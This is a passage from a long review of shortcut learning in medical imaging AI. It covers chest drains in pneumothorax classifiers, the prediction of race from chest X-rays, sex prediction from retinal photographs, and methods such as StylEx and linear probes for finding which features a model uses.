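| Pneumothorax patients in the test set | AUC at Stanford | AUC at the NIH |
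|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

At the NIH, the network's AUC was 0.811 for treated pneumothorax patients but only 0.655 for untreated ones. Its AUC on the mixed test at Stanford was 0.810, so if the NIH test set had contained only treated patients, the network would have seemed to transfer perfectly. Some of the difference between treated and untreated patients might arise because patients with drains tend to have larger, more visible collapses. The researchers could have tested this by editing drains out of the images.

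Such comparisons also depend on accurate drain labels. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and found a smaller gap. The model's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Software had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax. The researchers looked at five X-rays and found drains in three that the software had labelled drain-free. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes like these could distort the comparison.

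Once someone has named the drain as a shortcut, developers can train the classifier to rely on it less. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had clinicians describe the problem to a coding agent, which then adjusted the training of a pneumothorax classifier. The partial correlation used to measure the classifier's reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUC on X-rays without drains improved in every patient group they tested.

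### What a change in AUC can mean

Testing at several hospitals was uncommon for a long time, even for commercial products. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 151 imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by November 2021. Only 34% had been validated at more than one institution, with the institutions named.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). When the same diseases were compared, one network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH X-rays to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 on NIH X-rays to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise probably reflects better labels, because five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, while software extracted the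 NIH labels from written reports. Better labels could also hide a loss caused by a shortcut, so a higher AUC at a new hospital does not rule one out.

AUC can also miss a practical failure, because it measures only how well a network ranks patients. At Stanford, the same network still had an AUC above 0.82 for fluid in the lungs, but with the decision threshold chosen at the NIH, it detected fewer than 1% of patients with the condition, down from 42%. This failure need not involve a shortcut, because a general shift in the scores would have the same effect.

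Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether attribution maps could identify the networks' false positives. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. This never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. The maps for false positives were usually as plausible as those for correct findings.

An auditor without outside data can look for a warning in the training data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, shuffled the pixels of each X-ray at random and trained a new network on the result. Shuffling destroys all anatomy and keeps only the number of pixels at each brightness. If the new network still predicts the disease, brightness alone carries information about the label, possibly because different scanners handled different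 patients. They estimate the AUC at another hospital as

$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5 .$$

For COVID-19 X-rays, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.99 and the one trained on shuffled data had an AUC of 0.80. The estimated AUC was 0.68, close to the 0.64 the ordinary network achieved on outside data. Networks trained on shuffled data did little better than chance on shuffled data from elsewhere, so they had mostly learned features specific to the source.

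The estimate was less accurate for heart recordings, at 0.52 when the true value was 0.70. Brightness can also carry valid information, since COVID-19 makes the lungs look whiter. And the audited network may not use brightness at all, because it is a different network from the shuffled one.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for named features instead, using networks that detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Both methods would probably miss the engineer's hospital tag, because it is not a difference in sharpness or contrast, and shuffling would scatter its few pixels among all the others.

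## Race in chest X-rays: the search for what the model sees

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict a patient's race from chest X-rays, and the networks were almost always right. Nobody could point to the signal the networks used, whereas a side marker or a chest drain is easy to see once someone has pointed it out. Radiologists generally believe that predicting race from an X-ray is impossible, and according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, they do no better than chance at it.

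Gichoya and colleagues use "race" to mean a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. Their labels record how patients described themselves. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded this group differently, and several other groups because they were too small.

The chest X-rays came from hospitals in Boston (the MIMIC-CXR dataset), Stanford (CheXpert) and Atlanta (Emory University). The AUC for telling one group from the rest was between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that supplied no training images. Networks that only had to distinguish Black from White patients scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had reached only 0.66, on 1,296 chest X-rays from another institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect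 its training method explains the lower score, but they had no access to those images.

The networks were trained to predict race, so their success shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not whether networks trained to detect disease use it.

### Testing the explanations one by one

Gichoya and colleagues then tested a list of features that might reveal a patient's race. This was a concept audit in all but name.

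The researchers used two kinds of test. In one, they checked whether a simple model could predict race from the suspected property alone, such as the patient's body-mass index. In the other, they removed the property from the images or held it constant, and checked whether an image network could still predict race. The table combines their results with figures for parts of the image, which come from an earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021).

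| Suspected source | AUC using only this | AUC of an image network with this removed or held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 | |
| Average brightness | 0.50 | |
| Brightness of bone | | 0.94–0.96 |
| One ninth of the image | 0.60–0.88 | 0.90–0.91 |

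The result for body-mass index rules out the possibility that the network simply recognises heavier patients. The network could still be using body shape, because an X-ray shows where people carry their weight, and this can differ between two people with the same index.

Two results suggest that the network wasn't relying on disease to predict race, even though some illnesses are more common in some groups. The diagnostic labels alone predicted race poorly, and the image network still worked on X-rays labelled "no finding". But when the researchers trained a network on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, a figure they list without discussing. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the network may have had too little data to learn from, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

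Earlier research had found higher average bone density in Black patients than in White patients. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum and trained new networks. These identified race almost as well as the original networks, so they did not need differences among the brightest pixels. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check how much bone remained visible.

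They also considered the effects of discrimination and hardship on health. If these effects accumulate over a lifetime and show up in the body, race should be easier to recognise in older patients, but it was about equally easy in every age group, and in men and women.

### Looking in every part of the image

Banerjee and colleagues next tested whether race showed in only one place, such as a marker in a corner. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to tell White patients from the others with one square blacked out. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing, so no single marker or organ was necessary. Networks given only one square had AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row, about 0.81 with one from the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 with one from the bottom row.

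The network did best with the whole image, and removing the lungs hurt performance less than keeping only the lungs. When the researchers covered the areas that attribution maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The covering itself may have caused some of that fall, because the training images contained no large blank rectangles.

Attribution worked better on magnetic resonance images of the heart. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, attribution maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. Networks still predicted race well after the researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse on images cropped tightly around it. The information about race was therefore mostly outside the heart.

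Gichoya and colleagues also separated coarse from fine detail in chest X-rays. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which broad waves produce the overall shapes and narrow ones produce edges and texture. Networks trained without the narrow waves could still predict race until the images were badly blurred. Those trained without the broad waves could do so on images that the radiologists on the team no longer recognised as X-rays. The signal was therefore not confined to either anatomy or texture.

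Reducing the resolution gave a similar result. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels, and was better than chance even at 4 by 4, which can show little more than how bright each part of the image is.

Finally, the researchers trained networks on images from a single type of machine and from a single hospital, and these also predicted race well. This rules out the explanation that the networks predicted race only by recognising the scanner or the hospital, as some of the COVID-19 classifiers seem to have done with disease. Performance fell on photographs of X-rays but remained better than chance.

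### Why the signal survived every test

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features responsible. The answer may not have been among the explanations they tested. The tests could also have rejected explanations that were partly right.

A network could predict race with an AUC of 0.87 from the top left of the nine squares alone. Yet blacking out that square made no more difference than blacking out any other, because the rest of the image also contains enough information to predict race. A test that removes one source of information at a time can't detect a source if the remaining ones can replace it.

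The tests of single properties have the opposite weakness, since a property that predicts race poorly alone may still contribute to a good prediction. Suppose that $n$ independent signals each have an AUC of $A$, and that each follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. Combining them gives

$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each signal has an AUC of 0.65, about as much as all the recorded patient variables together, then four of them reach 0.78 and 24 reach 0.97. Removing one of the 24 lowers the AUC from 0.970 to 0.968, and removing half of them still leaves 0.91. An auditor who tested the 24 signals separately would find that each was weak and none was necessary. She might reject them all, although together they explain everything.

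Real signals overlap, so it would take more than 24 of them. Nobody has shown that race recognition works this way, but the tests are consistent with it, and Gichoya and colleagues say a combination of features could be partly responsible.

There is some direct evidence that sex and age contribute. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on Stanford X-rays to tell White patients from all others, and tested it on Boston X-rays. The test set was varied so that a given percentage of the White patients were women and the same percentage of the other patients were men. As this percentage rose from 0 to 100, the AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87. In a similar test with age, it fell to 0.85.

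Bachina and colleagues conclude that race prediction may depend primarily on such confounders, but their figures don't support this for sex. By their definition, at 0 all the White patients are men and all the others are women, and at 100 the reverse is true. If the network had relied mainly on sex, reversing the link between sex and race would have lowered the AUC by far more than 0.06.

The conclusion is more convincing for ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), networks predicted race from the most informative view with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the group and the hospital. A simple model given only a list of the patient's other illnesses reached an AUC of 0.62 at distinguishing White patients from the rest, about as good as the video network trained at the same hospital.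 When Duffy and colleagues changed how closely age or sex was linked to race in the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The signal in these videos is weak, and known confounders could account for most of it. The signal in chest X-rays is much stronger, and the recorded confounders leave most of it unexplained.

### Counting shades of grey

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tried removing the structure of the image altogether. They took 298,827 chest X-rays from three academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR, and counted what percentage of the pixels in each image had each of 255 shades of grey. The counts don't record where any pixel was. (Shuffling the pixels, as Ong Ly and colleagues did with COVID-19 X-rays, preserves the same information.)

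From the counts alone, the best model separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77, and the same type of model separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.70. The 2022 tests had missed this information. Average brightness had scored 0.50, but the counts can distinguish images that have the same average, such as one that is uniformly mid-grey and one that is half black and half white.

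It is less clear what the counts represent. Darker shades, which mostly correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, were more common in X-rays of Black patients, while a range of bright shades corresponding to bone and some organs was less common. However, a pixel's shade does not identify a tissue, because it depends on everything the beam passed through, the machine's settings and software processing. Burns and colleagues point out that the counts still contain information about body shape, and that the networks in the 2022 study may not have used the counts.

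One test of the machine's role used only X-rays from a single make and model, taken at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. A network given the whole image still had an AUC of 0.99. This is good evidence that machine model, voltage and exposure do not explain most of the signal, and it strengthens the 2022 result for single machines.

The same controls are hard to interpret for the counts. A network using the counts separated Black patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.75 when only the voltage was fixed. When exposure was fixed too, the AUC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. But judging by the sample sizes Burns and colleagues list for their statistical tests, fixing exposure as well removed only about 2% of the images. They trained each network once, so the drop may reflect an unlucky training run more than any effect of exposure.

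### How staff took the X-ray

Voltage and exposure are two of many acquisition parameters, which describe how staff took an X-ray and how software processed it. These parameters could reveal race if hospitals X-ray different groups in different ways. For example, if patients from one group tend to arrive sicker, more of them will have an X-ray in bed with a portable machine.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications), Lotter (2024) found that these parameters affect race predictions and that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a diagnostic network labels sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite this work as evidence that view position is a major contributor to race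 detection, so they excluded side views from their own data.

This contradicts the strongest claim in the 2022 paper, where Gichoya and colleagues state in their summary that race detection is not due to imaging-related stand-ins for race. They argued this partly on the grounds that all patients at the Boston and Stanford hospitals had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", but they had not shown this. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in the Boston dataset came from portable machines. A single hospital can therefore take X-rays in different ways, so training on one hospital's images does not hold the view constant.

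A model that also predicts race accurately at other hospitals could still be relying on how the X-rays were taken, because hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta may all X-ray the same groups at the bedside more often.

But Lotter's result is compatible with a weaker claim in *Reading Race*, that scanner settings and similar factors are "insufficient" by themselves. A simple calculation supports this for the view. If a share $p$ of one group and a share $q$ of the other have portable X-rays, then the AUC from this fact alone is

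$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{p - q}{2}.$$

With shares of 70% and 50%, the AUC is 0.60. To reach 0.97, the shares would have to be about 97% and 3%, which is unlikely at any hospital. Software processing can vary in many more ways than the view, so it could carry more information. Acquisition parameters are probably part of the signal. Gichoya and colleagues were probably wrong to dismiss them, but right that they had not found the whole explanation.

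The same caution applies to the reduction in bias. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared patients from the same hospital whose X-rays were taken from the same view, and still found that false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 102 of 117 chest X-ray models. So even if the view causes some of the unequal errors, it is not the only cause.

### Differences described in words

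All these researchers had to choose which explanations to test. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates possible explanations. Given two sets of X-rays, it describes what is more common in one set than in the other.

The system first draws 20 X-rays from each set. A model trained on chest X-rays writes a report for each image, and a language model reads the reports, looks at the images and suggests differences. A third model, similar to CLIP but trained on chest X-rays, then checks each suggestion against the full sets. If $v(x, c)$ measures how well image $x$ matches description $c$, the score is

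$$s_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\, v(x, c) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\, v(x, c),$$

the average match in set $A$ minus the average match in set $B$. The best suggestions go back to the language model for another round, together with enlarged crops of the areas where it expects to see them.

Shen and colleagues tested this on 57 pairs of sets whose differences they already knew. The top suggestion was right 47% of the time, counting partial matches as half, compared with 2% for an earlier system designed for everyday photographs. On the 13 hardest pairs, it was right 23% of the time. The method can therefore find differences it wasn't told about, but each suggestion needs checking.

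The researchers trained a classifier to predict race from chest X-rays, using 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. It was about 75% accurate. They kept only the X-rays of White and Asian patients for which the classifier was more than 95% confident, then used RadDiff to compare the two groups.

In the White group, the system more often reported implanted ports for delivering drugs, breathing tubes at a particular height, hernias, and fluid around the lungs. In the Asian group, it more often reported well-expanded lungs and normal findings, but also a small collapsed lung and a large lung mass. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian group described normal findings, compared with none for the White group.

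Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, and that the differences are mostly procedural rather than anatomical. The evidence for this is weak. Of the five differences they show for the White group, only two concern devices, and three are medical conditions. Disease labels also predicted race poorly in the 2022 study, with an AUC of at most 0.61, even though one of the 14 labels recorded tubes and other devices.

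More importantly, RadDiff compares two sets of images without examining how the classifier works. White patients in the dataset may have been older or sicker, in which case the sets would differ in ports and hernias whether or not the classifier used them. Nobody edited the ports out of the X-rays to see whether the predictions changed. Radiologists confirmed that the findings made clinical sense, but they were judging the descriptions rather than the classifier.

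The classifier predicted race and did not diagnose anyone, though the researchers also describe it as underdiagnosing Asian patients. The reports of normal lungs could mean that the Asian patients in these X-rays were healthier, or that the model that wrote the reports failed to detect their illnesses. Finding out which would require reliable diagnoses for the same patients.

RadDiff narrows the search further by instructing the language model to focus on anatomy and disease, and to drop artifacts when it refines its suggestions. A difference in exposure or image processing was therefore unlikely to reach the list, even if the classifier depended on it.

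## Sex, age and other traits in eye photographs: new signal or shortcut

A few years before the work on race in chest X-rays, researchers at Google predicted people's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. As with race in X-rays, doctors knew of no way to see this trait in the images. Retinal photographs show blood vessels, the optic disc (a bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula, the area of sharpest vision. Eye doctors could see damage from diabetes or high blood pressure in them, and earlier studies had linked the width of the vessels to heart disease.

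Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients. The patients came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The table compares the networks' predictions with a guess that ignores the photograph. For traits measured on a scale, such as age, that guess is the average for every patient.

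| Trait | Network | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |
| Age | Off by 3.3 years | Off by 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | Off by 11.4 mmHg | Off by 14.6 mmHg |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | Off by 1.39 points | Off by 1.67 points |
| Body-mass index | Off by 3.3 | Off by 3.6 |

The results for sex and age are striking, while the one for body-mass index is barely better than guessing.

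Another network predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone. Age, sex, blood pressure, body-mass index and smoking together scored 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raised this only to 0.73. So the network may have predicted these events mostly by estimating age and blood pressure. Only 105 of the test patients had such an event, so small differences between these scores are unreliable.

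To find out where in the photographs the information was, three ophthalmologists looked at 100 attention maps for each trait without knowing which trait a map was for. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. However, Poplin and colleagues made the maps with separate, smaller networks, which may have used different features than the accurate networks did.

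### Three explanations and what they predict

When a network predicts a trait that experts cannot see in eye photographs, it may be using real anatomy, such as a difference between men's and women's blood vessels. It may instead be using an effect of how the photographs were taken. For example, if one clinic saw mostly men and its camera added a blue tint, the network could use the tint to predict sex. It may also be using another difference between the groups photographed. If the men in a dataset are older on average than the women, the network can partly predict sex by estimating age.

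These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | At a new site | In matched samples | In edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real anatomy | Still works on similar patients and good images | Still works | Changing the anatomy changes the prediction |
| How staff took the image | Fails where staff work differently | Fails when both groups have the same cameras and clinics | Changing the tint or exposure changes the prediction |
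| Who sat for the image | Fails where the groups differ in other ways | Fails when the groups match on the variable responsible | Changing signs of that variable, such as ageing, changes the prediction |

None of these tests is enough alone. Two sites can share a shortcut, as hospitals do with chest drains, and researchers can match patients only on variables they have recorded. Editing an image tests whether the model relies on a feature, but signs of ageing are also anatomy, so an edit can't separate the first explanation from the third. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task, since eyeliner is reasonable evidence of a person's sex but bad evidence of anaemia.

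UK Biobank used a single camera model for all its retinal photographs, so differences between camera models can't explain the result for sex there. But Poplin and colleagues took their training and test patients from the same two programmes, so they didn't test the model at a new site. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

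Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on UK Biobank photographs and tested it on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. At the new centre, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. Although a fall in accuracy on new data can be a sign of a shortcut, this pattern is consistent with the model using real anatomy that disease can hide or distort.

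*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) describes a model by Munk and colleagues that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from retinal photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans made by optical coherence tomography, which measures the layers of the retina in depth. A tint in the photographs could not explain the result for the scans.

The evidence for blood pressure is similar but weaker. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) mentions a model for high blood pressure that improved when it was given only the extracted vessels, without the photograph's colour and background, but its AUC was still only 0.65.

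### Drawing one change at a time

These tests can support an anatomical explanation without identifying the feature. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues tried to make the features visible with a method called StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). StylEx changes one attribute at a time, whereas image translation, which DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 X-rays, changes everything that separates two groups at once. The StylEx generator also learns from the classifier under study.

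An encoder $E$ summarises an image $x$ as a list of numbers, and a generator $G$ redraws the image from them. Together they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \text{KL}\big(C(x),\, C(G(E(x)))\big).$$

The first term penalises unrealistic images, and the second penalises differences from the original. The third compares the classifier's predictions $C$ for the original and the redrawn image, and is zero if they agree. An ordinary generator might leave out a faint detail because it hardly affects how the image looks, but here the third term penalises the omission if it changes the classifier's prediction.

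The generator has 5,952 internal numbers that control the image it draws. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and often unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining number by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class, and recorded how often the predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. They kept a number if the probability moved this much in more than about 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one class, and if the effect had a consistent direction.

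For example, suppose one number controls the thickness of eyeliner. If raising it moves the predicted probability of anaemia from 0.20 to 0.41 in one photograph and from 0.30 to 0.38 in another, only the first change is large enough to count. If changes of this size occur in 70 of the 500 photographs of anaemic patients (14%) and 60 of the 500 others (12%), the number is kept. About ten attributes per classifier were kept.

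### How the panel sorted the attributes

Lang and colleagues showed animations of the attributes to a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each kind of image. The specialist first described what was changing. The other members added their own explanations and searched the literature, and then the panel met to discuss them. The table gives one attribute for each of the eight tasks.

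| Image | Task and AUC | Change that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Smoker, 0.71 | Wider veins | Known |
| Retina | High systolic pressure, 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known |
| Retina | Male sex, 0.94 | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Unexplained |
| Front of the eye | Cataract, 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin (anaemia), 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
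| Front of the eye | High HbA1c, 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal, 0.97 | Darker image | Probable confounder |
| Chest X-ray | Black race, 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |

The method recovered some features that doctors already recognise. Eyeliner is the clearest shortcut. The classifier also predicted sex and age, so Lang and colleagues could check whether each attribute affected those predictions too. Thicker eyeliner raised the scores for both female sex and anaemia, which is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a stand-in for sex. This check works only for confounders that researchers choose in advance, here sex and being over 60.

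The panel suggested that disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, could explain the pale eyelid margin. This is plausible, but nobody examined the patients' glands. The attribute for male sex was harder to explain because earlier research suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

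One interpretation depended on knowing how the data were collected. A thicker pale ring around the cornea, a common sign of old age, lowered the score for high HbA1c, although HbA1c tends to rise with age. A researcher familiar with the dataset knew that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease by age supported this explanation. Without that researcher, a panel of eye doctors might have looked for a biological cause.

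Lang and colleagues ran the classifiers on the edited images, so the images give good evidence that the classifiers respond to these attributes. But the panel relied mainly on published research and its own reasoning to decide which attributes were known, new or confounded. Researchers could test the eyeliner explanation by measuring the classifier's performance among women only, or among women with similar make-up. Lang and colleagues present the interpretations as hypotheses and recommend further studies of this kind.

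### What the generator and the panel can miss

A generator can reveal a shortcut only if it can draw the feature involved. StylEx needs standardised images and works poorly when backgrounds and camera angles vary. Lang and colleagues also discarded 2,048 numbers that might control the overall layout of the image, so the method could miss a shortcut there.

The classifier could give the original and redrawn images identical scores even if the generator had lost a cue. The generator receives the original score as an extra input, so it could lose a small hospital tag, exaggerate another feature the classifier responds to, and still produce an image with the same score.

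It is also unclear how much the surviving attributes matter in ordinary images. A shift of four standard deviations produces an eye that few patients would have. Lang and colleagues did not test how far a classifier's AUC falls when all ten or so attributes are held constant, so an auditor cannot tell whether the list is missing something.

The panel also saw only some of the attributes the generator found. Because time was limited, one expert in each field chose which ones to show, partly by whether the change was clear and physiologically plausible. Selecting for plausibility is sensible when looking for new biology, but it works badly for finding shortcuts, which often make no physiological sense. The experts could not describe or explain some attributes that visibly changed the image.

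### From explanations to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used explanations only as a source of hypotheses. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, with an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public dataset. They then examined attribution maps and images altered to shift the network's prediction towards male or female. The "male" images had extra vessel-like structures and a more prominent optic disc.

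They derived 14 measurable hypotheses from this, for example that men's vessels have more branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and retested the nine that passed on another 400. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), gives the effect sizes, meaning the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

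| Measurement | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions between vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel area, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
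| Vessel area, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel area, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank in the second round, and four nearly disappeared. Without that round, an auditor would have reported nine sex differences instead of five. The five confirmed results may still be slightly overstated, because the 400 photographs came from 297 patients and the statistical test treated two eyes of the same person as independent.

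The confirmed differences are also too small to explain what networks can do. If a measurement is normally distributed with the same spread in both sexes, an effect size $d$ gives

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The five measurements would have AUCs between 0.55 and 0.58. If they were independent, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.55, for an AUC of 0.65. Several of them describe the same vessels, so the real figure is probably lower. An AUC of 0.97, as in the work by Poplin and colleagues, needs an effect size of about 2.7.

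Delavari and colleagues argue in the earlier version that the network uses these differences, since the hypotheses came from the network. They did not test this by editing the vessels or the brightness around the disc. Their measurements therefore show that these features differ between men and women, but not that the network relies on them. StylEx does show reliance, though without measuring eyes to confirm the difference.

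The researchers tested whether people could learn to tell men's eyes from women's in the photographs. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists picked the man's eye from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than chance or than 31 people with no experience of such photographs. The training took about 15 minutes and included a presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists did significantly better.

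This is good evidence that people can see a difference in the photographs, but weaker evidence that they relied on the five features to see it. Accuracy on such pairs is equivalent to an AUC, and the ophthalmologists already scored 74.3% during practice, well above the AUC of 0.65 estimated for the five features. The feedback may have taught them to use a difference that nobody had named. A group that received feedback without the presentation would have helped to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the presentation.

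Other researchers have done better with measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* (2023) cites an AUC of 0.78 for young adults from features such as colour, optic disc shape and the position of an artery. This is still well below 0.97.

### Matched patients and the remaining gap

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the signal for sex is real. They selected 2,967 photographs of patients with diabetic eye disease so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, HbA1c and severity of disease. Two networks still predicted sex, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The women remained slightly older, but the effect size for age was 0.16, which alone would give an AUC of only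 about 0.55. Age can't explain the result, and the other matched variables probably can't either.

The attribution maps from this study are less convincing. They highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetic eye disease may develop differently in the two sexes, though they acknowledge that the maps do not identify the features the network used. But their 2023 paper cites an earlier network that mostly used the optic disc as evidence of a male eye and the macula as evidence of a female one, so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes.

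Results from new sites, matched patients and a second kind of scan all suggest that the sex signal comes mainly from real anatomy, but which anatomy is still largely unknown. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), from a study on the Japanese island of Kumejima, describes the features behind the predictions as still hard to identify, even with heatmaps and measurements.

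Networks may predict sex partly from the length of the eye from front to back, which they can estimate from a retinal photograph to within about 0.56 mm. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024), a paper from Kumejima, examines whether a sex score based on measured retinal features is related to eye length or body height. If a network's AUC fell greatly when men and women were matched on eye length, the network would have been relying mostly on eye size, which is real anatomy, rather than on a separate sex difference in the retina.

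## Whether diagnostic models use the demographic information they encode

A network trained to detect disease may also pick up signs of a patient's race, sex or age, and these may influence its diagnoses.

Researchers usually check a diagnostic network for demographic information with a linear probe, here a new last layer trained to predict race from the network's activations. Gichoya and colleagues were able to predict race from a diagnostic network this way, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses.

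A small example shows why a probe can't settle the question. Suppose the layer before the output has two units, and the disease score is their sum.

| Patient | Activations | Disease score (sum) | First unit minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Ill, group 2 | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Healthy, group 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy, group 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

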